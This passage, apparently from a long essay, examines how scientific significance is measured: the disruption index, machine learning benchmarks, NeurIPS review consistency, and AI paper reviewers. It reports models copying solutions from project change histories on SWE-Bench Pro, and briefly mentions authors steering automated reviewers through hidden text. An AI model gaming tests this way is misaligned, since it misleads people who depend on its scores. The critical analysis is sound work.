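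According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the reply also shows that one in five works in the critics' sample isn't research. The sample includes editorials, obituaries and even children's books, which cite nothing because such works normally don't. This is a fair complaint about the data. About 22 per cent of the papers in the critics' second database scored 1, compared with about 4 per cent in the data Park and his co-authors had used. But removing that 4 per cent was enough to flatten the original curve, so the complaint doesn't rescue the original figures. (Some of those papers may really have been disruptive, which is the best argument against removing them all.)

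INSEAD describes the remaining decline as large, equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That gap may be small on this index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) gives Nobel-winning papers from 1945 to 2009 an average five-year score of only 0.02. If the reply's figure for them is similar, the remaining decline is tiny compared with a fall from 0.52 to 0.04.

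### Longer reference lists

Scientists also now cite more works per paper, a problem that correcting the records doesn't remove. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that a longer reference list is more likely to include a very highly cited paper. Citing one increases k and pushes the score towards zero, as the famous reference did in the example. In their simulations, the spread of scores became much more stable over time once journals capped the length of reference lists.

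Petersen's group then reanalyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) and found that, after controls, the decline in disruption was no larger than noise. Defenders of the original study object that most of the decline happened before 1995, and that the reanalysis left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which might include disruptive work.

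That objection comes from *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a list of 105 studies that Park, Leahey and Funk helped to compile. The large majority report a decline, but many apply the same index to the same few databases and may share the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The studies that don't use citations are more useful. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others cover cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, so they provide little evidence about science. In the phone study, each company's first products scored highest, perhaps because the earliest items in any collection have few predecessors to resemble.

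A real but much smaller decline currently seems most likely. One study on the list found that the share of papers with positive scores fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Such a decline would not mean that breakthroughs are running out, since science may simply have added many ordinary papers.

### Do recognised breakthroughs score highly?

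Wu, Wang and Evans supported the index by reporting that Nobel-winning papers scored, on average, in the top 2 per cent. The 2025 recheck put the average in about the top 7 per cent over five years. It also found that a few very high scores raised the average to that level, and that most of the papers scored below zero.

The five-year limit on citations probably lowers the scores of Nobel-winning papers. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) used citations from a much longer period, and only 21 per cent of 511 Nobel-winning papers scored below zero. The samples differ, but the patent on Google's method of ranking web pages also started near zero and took years to reach 0.37. At first people cite a new idea alongside the old ones, and they stop citing the old ones later, if at all.

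Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested the index on six sets of papers that experts had singled out. The table gives the probability that an index ranks a randomly chosen recognised paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is for their own alternative, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, so that a longer reference list can't steadily add to k.

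| Recognised papers | Papers tested | Disruption index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

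The original index does worse than chance on the last two sets. Experts who choose a breakthrough of the year evidently aren't looking for papers that later work cites without also citing their references.

Huang and Xie also used their index to re-examine team size. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, the opposite of the 2019 result. Larger teams cite more references, and Huang and Xie argue that this alone lowers these teams' scores on the original index. When they randomly deleted references until large teams' lists were as short as single authors', large teams scored higher than single authors on the original index too.

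Wu, now writing with Yiling Lin and Lulin Yang, replied the same month. Their main example is a 1995 paper by Davis and others on Bose–Einstein condensates, a state of matter that certain atoms enter when extremely cold. Another group had just made one with rubidium, and Davis's group used sodium to make one more than a hundred times larger. The work won a Nobel Prize but clearly extended the earlier discovery. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and 0.61 on the one-reference index. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that score negative on the original index, 106 score positive on the new one.

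Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way the index is calculated. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 50. Even if all 50 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, the paper's score against that reference is (950 − 50)/1,000, or 0.9. Most references have far fewer citations than a prize-winning paper, so they move its average score towards 1, whatever later authors thought of them.

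This is a more serious problem than the misplaced sodium paper. If a paper can get a high score just by having many more citations than its sources, the one-reference index is partly a citation count, and we should expect it to pick out famous papers. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references can't explain the index's success, but the number of citations is the more obvious alternative explanation. Lin and colleagues found some evidence for it. When they ignored the minus sign on the original index, so that −0.55 counted as 0.55, its figure for Nobel-winning papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Prize-winning papers stand out because people cite them a lot relative to their sources, whether their scores are positive or negative.

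Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that those by several authors were still more likely to be in the bottom 5 per cent for disruption. This is evidence that the link between team size and disruption isn't purely an artefact of reference list length. But large teams' papers also attract more citations, which can move scores away from zero in both directions, so their papers might be overrepresented at the top as well. The bottom 5 per cent therefore can't show which teams are more disruptive on average.

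Prizes and milestone lists are also forms of peer credit, and the judges usually know how famous a paper is. Tags from reviewers are a little closer to a direct judgement of the work. In 2020 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues compared several versions of the index with tags on about 120,000 papers from F1000Prime, a service whose experts recommend published papers and mark, for example, those that report new findings. The version that did slightly better than the rest counts a later paper towards j only if that paper cites at least five of the references, so a single famous reference distorts the score less.

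### Whose habits does the index measure?

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, defend a narrower interpretation, in which the index shows whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. On this view, the index compares two answers to the same question but does not measure how much the question matters. A paper could thoroughly displace the leading work on a trivial problem, and a measurement that confirmed a major theory could be very significant and still score below zero.

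Even displacement is hard to measure from citations. Funk and Owen-Smith chose patents partly because inventors have legal reasons to cite accurately. Leaving out a relevant predecessor can invalidate a patent, and adding irrelevant ones weakens it. A scientist who leaves out a predecessor may annoy a colleague but faces no similar legal risk.

Citation habits also differ between countries. In 2026 a policy article in *Science* by Cui and others argued that countries with younger scientists do more disruptive work, and contrasted China and India with the United States and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, re-examined the data and found that the article had left the top countries unlabelled. These were Iraq, where 57.5 per cent of articles had positive scores, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. India had 34.3 per cent and China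 26.9. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may be replacing internationally known references with local ones. They can't prove this, but it is a more plausible explanation than exceptional scientific innovation in Iraq.

In the social sciences, a high disruption score is mostly noise, according to a 2026 study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises their explanation that researchers relabel old ideas, miss citations and ignore neighbouring subfields.

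The Matthew effect can also make a paper look disruptive. Suppose a famous laboratory extends an obscure laboratory's result, and the obscure paper is its only reference. Of 100 later papers, 60 cite only the famous paper, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the obscure one. The famous paper scores 0.4. If the 60 had also cited the obscure paper, the famous paper would have scored −0.8. The research is the same in both cases, so the index fails the prestige test whenever readers cite only the better-known laboratory.

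The disruption index handles neglected work no better than citation counts do. A paper that nobody cites scores zero if other papers cite its references, and otherwise has no score. Huang and Xie had to leave uncited papers out, which removed 39 per cent of single-author papers but only 14.5 per cent of papers with ten or more authors. The index can measure how a community treated the work it noticed. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses it in roughly this way, to measure how scientists recognise a paper's innovativeness, which makes the index a form of peer credit.

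If universities began to reward high scores, authors could also raise their scores by leaving out references, which is easier than coercing or buying citations. In the earlier example, dropping the famous reference raises the paper's score from −0.03 back to 0.25.

Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner used ordinary citations but tried to reward judgement. *A Measure of Research Taste* (2021) defines taste as a researcher's ability to focus on work with impact. Their score, CAP, depends on how much a researcher has published recently and how much impact that work had, and it can fall if researchers publish faster than they find worthwhile opportunities. This would discourage the bulk publishing that Merton worried about. But it treats taste as the ability to produce work that others cite, and language models also favour highly cited work. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific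 reputation* (2021), Koltun and Hafner judged other citation measures by how well they identified winners of scientific awards. Awards are also a form of credit, so a measure that identifies the winners still hasn't passed the prediction test.

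## Benchmark records as credit in machine learning

Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from examples, cite papers and give awards, as other scientists do. But they can also compare programs by running them on the same test, called a benchmark. They call the best published score on a benchmark the state of the art (SOTA), and a paper that reports a better score has an obvious claim to be a contribution.

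A benchmark's organisers collect examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs, and split them into a training set and a test set. Researchers can use the training set however they like. They then run the trained program on the test set and get a single score, which determines its rank. In the strictest benchmarks, the organisers keep the test answers secret so that nobody can tune a program to them, but most organisers don't. Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians wanted them locked away.

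Before benchmarks, researchers in the field got credit much as Merton described, for being first. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of people who work on language technology, found that senior researchers remembered a small community where everybody knew each other and people impressed one another with demonstrations of things no machine had done before. This kind of credit works only if the community can keep track of who was first. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew so large that, in one researcher's words, "nobody owned the first evers anymore".

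### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, provides the best case for treating a record as a sign of significance. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a contest in which programs had to identify the object in a picture. AlexNet, a neural network with many layers built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won in 2012, beating the runner-up by about ten percentage points.

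Many researchers had looked down on this approach, known as deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark people understood. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. A referee who disliked neural networks could easily reject a paper about them, but a program's score did not depend on who submitted it or what the referee thought of it, so in this respect a benchmark does well on the prestige test.

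ImageNet scores are also good predictors of how models compare on other data. Hardt reports that models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

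### Did researchers wear out the test?

Thousands of researchers tuned their programs against the same ImageNet pictures for years, so later records might reflect only familiarity with those pictures. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took them from the same website and period as the originals and hired people to label them under the original instructions.

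Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy typically falling by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 5-point lead on the old pictures became a lead of about 5.5 points on the new ones. If later models had mainly learned the quirks of the old pictures, their leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

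AlexNet beat the researchers' version of the older method by 21 points on the original test images and 20 on the new ones. Both gaps overstate AlexNet's advantage because that version was weaker than the one in the 2012 contest, but AlexNet's lead clearly wasn't an accident of the original test set.

Some of the later progress on ImageNet is more doubtful. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on corrected ones. Among weaker models, gains on the original labels came with nearly equal gains on the corrected labels, but among stronger models the two were less closely related. Several models were already more accurate than the original labels. Recht and colleagues' experiment might not have revealed this problem, because they copied the original labelling process and may have reproduced its typical mistakes.

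### What one score leaves out

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give a less favourable history of benchmarks. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged one another's work through peer review and slowly formed consensus, which Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. Rival camps disagreed about almost everything, and their projects disappointed funders, who withdrew their support. The US government then steered the field towards benchmarks on tasks of military and commercial interest. Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation, because it uses a measure of success chosen in advance, usually accuracy, and gives everyone clear results quickly.

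Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking worked, and say that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because researchers gave up control of their agenda. But they complain that the field ended up with a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger neural networks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists the methods that Koch and Peterson describe as fading quickly after about 2014, including boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. They argue that if researchers can get into high-status journals and conferences only by setting records, their safest choice is to improve a method that already works.

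Researchers may have dropped those methods because they were worse, which is what a good test should lead them to do. The complaint is more convincing about qualities that nobody scored. A method whose decisions people could understand, or one that used a tenth of the electricity, would not have set a record if it was two points less accurate. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large neural networks are harder for peers to judge by anything except the score because it is difficult to see how they work.

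Records also weaken the incentive that drew Kitcher's prize-seekers to the less popular method. On a benchmark, hundreds of people keep raising the favourite method's score, and a researcher working alone on another method gets no credit until she beats that score. AlexNet shows that a neglected method can overtake the favourite, but it won by a very large margin.

### The best of 27 chatbots

ImageNet-era rankings were stable partly because the models trained on the same images. Language models train on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so a model may score higher just because its training data resembled the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. He also warns that many current benchmarks combine scores across tasks, and that adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

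Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, seemed to avoid some of these problems because it had no fixed test. A visitor types a question, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each chatbot *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and beats chatbot *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were now using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

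*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest-rated version, like the most cited papers, has usually been lucky. If the random errors from a limited number of votes follow a bell curve, a single version has only a 2 per cent chance of scoring two standard errors or more above its true strength. With 27 versions, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one does, and the highest-rated version scores, on average, two standard errors above its true strength.

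In their own test, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the standard error was about 11. The table shows the expected gain from luck alone with a standard error of that size.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain, in standard errors | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
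| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A chatbot with a 22-point lead over another should win about 53 per cent of the votes between them. Users would barely notice the difference, but it could move a chatbot several places in the ranking, since four other models ranked between the two identical entries.

LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It also correctly pointed out that the two ratings of the identical model were within the normal margin of error, but a company that can choose between two such ratings will choose the higher one.

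The operators estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises the best score by only about 11 points. This is plausible because more votes reduce the standard error, and a simple calculation that assumes evenly matched opponents and no ties gives about 14. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, although their paper gives these as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. Part of that spread represents real differences between versions, and a company that finds its best version this way can offer the Arena's voters a better model.

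LMArena also says that the inflation shrinks as new votes come in. If a model has 2,000 votes when it is selected and then collects 18,000 more, only about a tenth of the inflation remains. But a company announces its record at the start, when the inflation is largest. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

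Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received about 20 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google about 19 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 30 per cent. To test whether this matters, they trained three versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons against a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, and the version whose training data was 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was slightly lower for the version with 70 per cent Arena data, at 65.9 per cent compared with 66.5 per cent for the version with none.

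LMArena replied that the experiment doesn't measure gains on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. But the Arena's organisers published ArenaHard, and its rankings agree closely with the Arena's, so a model that improves this much on ArenaHard would probably improve on the Arena too. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained that its models received too few votes. That is a reason to check their figures, but LMArena didn't deny that companies tested many versions and published only some of the results.

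### Broken questions and leaked answers

Benchmarks with fixed questions have different problems, including tests that reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, and AI companies routinely reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. One task required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions did not include that name, so a correct program that used another name would fail.

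The faulty tasks make up 82 of the 500. A model that solved every other task and failed these would score 83.6 per cent, and the record was already 80.9 per cent. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a good programmer might fail but a model could pass if it had seen the answers. All three models that OpenAI examined, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

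Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented its benchmark as harder and more resistant to leaked answers. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

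If OpenAI's estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

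### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set two records on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions, where a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another. The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember.

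The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

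OpenAI had argued for this kind of change five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the official harness, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

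Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the other score shows what customers can get from a model with its maker's tools. But many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with its maker's tools, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, both on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of the real world lacks.

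### How a record differs from priority

Setting a record and making a discovery first both earn credit for being ahead on a particular date, but only a record can later be broken. Newton's and Leibniz's supporters could argue for decades about who invented calculus first because the answer would never change. On the Arena, a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead back on November 21.

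Unlike the priority rule, which requires a new discovery, a benchmark record requires only a higher score, so researchers can divide one advance into many small records or set a record by luck. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas, notes that changing a program's random starting point can affect its score more than the improvement a paper reports. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, 16 of 39 models were statistically tied for first place in answering questions.

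The top models on ImageNet were also too close to rank reliably. In Recht and colleagues' study, PNASNet ranked first on the original images with 82.9 per cent accuracy, and NASNet ranked fourth with 82.5. On the new images, both scored 72.2 per cent to one decimal place, with NASNet first and PNASNet third. AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets, just above the older method it had made obsolete.

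## Models trained on reviewers' scores and journal rank

Nobody has correct labels for the importance of research papers, as ImageNet does for the contents of images, so engineers who want a model to judge papers train or test it on the decisions of reviewers and editors. Such a model can be only as good as those decisions. One machine learning conference has twice measured how often its reviewers would make the same decision again.

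### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS is a leading conference in machine learning, where conference papers carry the prestige that journal articles have in other fields. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after submissions had grown more than fivefold, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues published the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

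| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The process had become neither noisier nor better as the conference grew. The 2021 disagreement rate looks slightly lower partly because it counts 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6 per cent.

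Committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for a talk or a similar honour and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Authors' fame can't easily explain this, because reviewers did not see who had written the papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of committees that had disagreed about a paper. In 48 per cent of the answers they called the paper borderline, in 45 per cent they stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent they said the other committee was right.

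Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each reviewer's score into three parts. The first is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the second is how generous the reviewer generally is, and the third is an opinion of this paper that other reviewers don't share. After they removed the second part, the other two contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation came from individual reviewers' opinions.

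### Did the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of them published elsewhere, and for these the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

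They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when the items in a sample are similar. Height is likewise a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score most, since nearly all of them are tall. But conferences and funders most need help choosing among good candidates, and the scores did not help predict citations among accepted papers.

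Answers to other questions on the review form correlated more strongly with citations. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews had the highest, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to cite.

An engineer can't assume that a model trained on these reviewers' scores will identify the papers that other scientists later use. The reviewers may still have judged significance correctly, since citations are also a proxy and either measure, or both, may be wrong. Their main score also covered rigour, and a rigorous paper may lead to no further work.

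### What "human-level" means when humans disagree

The AI Scientist is a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released the first version in 2024, with an automated reviewer to grade the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer performs about as well as humans. A language model writes five reviews of a paper following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, then acts as the committee chair and decides whether to accept the paper. The team compared the reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, whose reviews are public.

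They measured agreement mainly by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 50 per cent. The human figures come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with one committee's decisions treated as correct and the other's as guesses.

| | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
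|---|---|---|---|
| Second NeurIPS committee | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 17% | 45% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The 2025 papers are the better test, because the model could not have seen the decisions on them during training. The model matched the human figure but made the opposite mistakes. ICLR accepted 32 per cent of its submissions in 2025. At the error rates in the table, the automated reviewer would accept about 620 of every 1,000 papers, including more than 350 that ICLR rejected. A reviewer with the human committee's error rates would accept about 270. The team could make the automated reviewer stricter, so the high acceptance rate may reflect its threshold more than its ability to tell stronger papers from weaker ones. Still, being "on par with human reviewers" does not mean that a conference could let the system make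 its decisions as it stands.

The human figure is also a low bar, because both committees are noisy. In 2014 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If scores follow bell curves and each committee accepts the top 23 per cent, that correlation implies a balanced accuracy of about 67 per cent, close to the 66 per cent observed in 2021. Under the same assumptions, a judge who knew exactly how committees would rate each paper on average would have a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent against any single committee. That is the most any reviewer could score, and the reviewer could reach it just by learning what committees like.

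The AI Scientist team then used the reviewer to measure its progress, and found that newer language models produced better papers. There is much less evidence from human reviewers. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions. One scored well enough to get in, though the team withdrew it as planned. At that acceptance rate, about two of three papers of typical quality would have got in. The team judged that none of its three was good enough for the main conference.

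### Habits of automated reviewers

Some evidence also suggests that language models overrate papers written by language models. *LLM-REVal* (2025) looked at the 15 pairs of papers on the same topics where automated reviewers had most strongly preferred the machine-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 per cent of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3 per cent. The sample is small, and picking the largest gaps makes the automated reviewers look worse than they usually are. But several reviewing models showed the same preference, which is a reason to doubt any progress chart in which one language model grades another's papers.

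The same doubt applies to studies of review quality. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared human and machine-written reviews of papers from ICLR and *Nature Communications*, partly by having a language model score them. A model that gives higher scores to machine-written papers may well do the same for machine-written reviews.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The models used a narrower range of ratings than the human reviewers. Their reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, and less often criticized computing costs. Two of the models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, came close to the human ratings for rejected papers and ordinary acceptances but gave relatively low ratings to papers chosen for talks. The study therefore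 warns that a model can separate acceptances from rejections without making finer distinctions. The warning is sensible, but the three shared choices at NeurIPS suggest that human committees can hardly make these distinctions either.

Some authors have tried to influence automated reviewers through the text of their papers, which is one more reason for a person to check the result.

A single model used everywhere would be far more consistent than human committees, and that consistency may be the most serious risk. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the number of references. They argue that when reviewers make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. If all those venues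 had used the same model, a paper it undervalued would have been rejected by every one of them. *LLM-REVal* describes a few papers that automated reviewers rejected through repeated rounds of revision, although ICLR's human reviewers had given them middling scores and the conference had accepted one.

### Guessing the journal from the idea

Conference decisions divide papers into two or three groups. Journal rank is a finer label and exists in nearly every field. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used it to train models in eight disciplines, from psychology to public administration. They prefer it to citations because editors decide before a paper is published, whereas citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal.

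Experts first sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, for example, the *Academy of Management Journal* is exceptional and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* is limited. A language model then turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the authors, the journal and the results. The team fine-tuned (further trained) several small models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field, each labelled with the tier of the journal that had published it. Finally, the models assigned tiers to pitches from articles published after June 2025.

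The fullest test was in management and used 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers, and included 11 leading general-purpose models from March 2026.

| Judge | Share of pitches in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| General-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
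| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best general-purpose model | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

In other fields, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. Training the small models was cheap, at about $10 per field for the one OpenAI hosts.

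A judgment counts as "right" here if it matches the tier of the journal that published the article. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of true quality. They also point out that even a perfect judge of ideas would get many pitches wrong, since a strong idea can end up in a minor journal because of poor execution and a modest one can reach a top journal through excellent methods.

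The fine-tuned model beat the experts at guessing the tier of the journal where an article had appeared, but the survey had asked the experts to rate the quality of the research idea. If an editor thought a pitch from the *Academy of Management Journal* was dull and rated it "limited", the benchmark counted this as an error, though the editor may have been right. The model, by contrast, had trained on 4,479 pitches labelled by journal tier. A fairer comparison would first show the experts a few hundred labelled pitches and ask them to guess the tier. A more useful one would test both against something other than the journal, such as whether other researchers could replicate the finding.

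The scoring also penalises judges who put the boundaries between tiers in different places. The experts barely agreed on exact tiers (0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed moderately on the order of the pitches (0.307 on a similar scale). Some general-purpose models had an extreme form of this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier, which would limit even a judge who could rank every pitch correctly to a score of about 38 per cent.

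Showing a judge two pitches and asking which is better avoids this problem. Gong and colleagues tried this with 300 pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose the pitch from the higher tier 84.3 per cent of the time. The same model without fine-tuning managed 76.0 per cent, and three other general-purpose models scored between 74.0 and 78.7. So models that looked almost useless at naming tiers could often pick the pitch from the better journal. Fine-tuning improved this ability, but a large part of its apparent benefit comes from teaching the model where the boundaries between tiers are. The study gives no pairwise figure for the experts, who might also have done much better on this test.

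### Ideas or topics?

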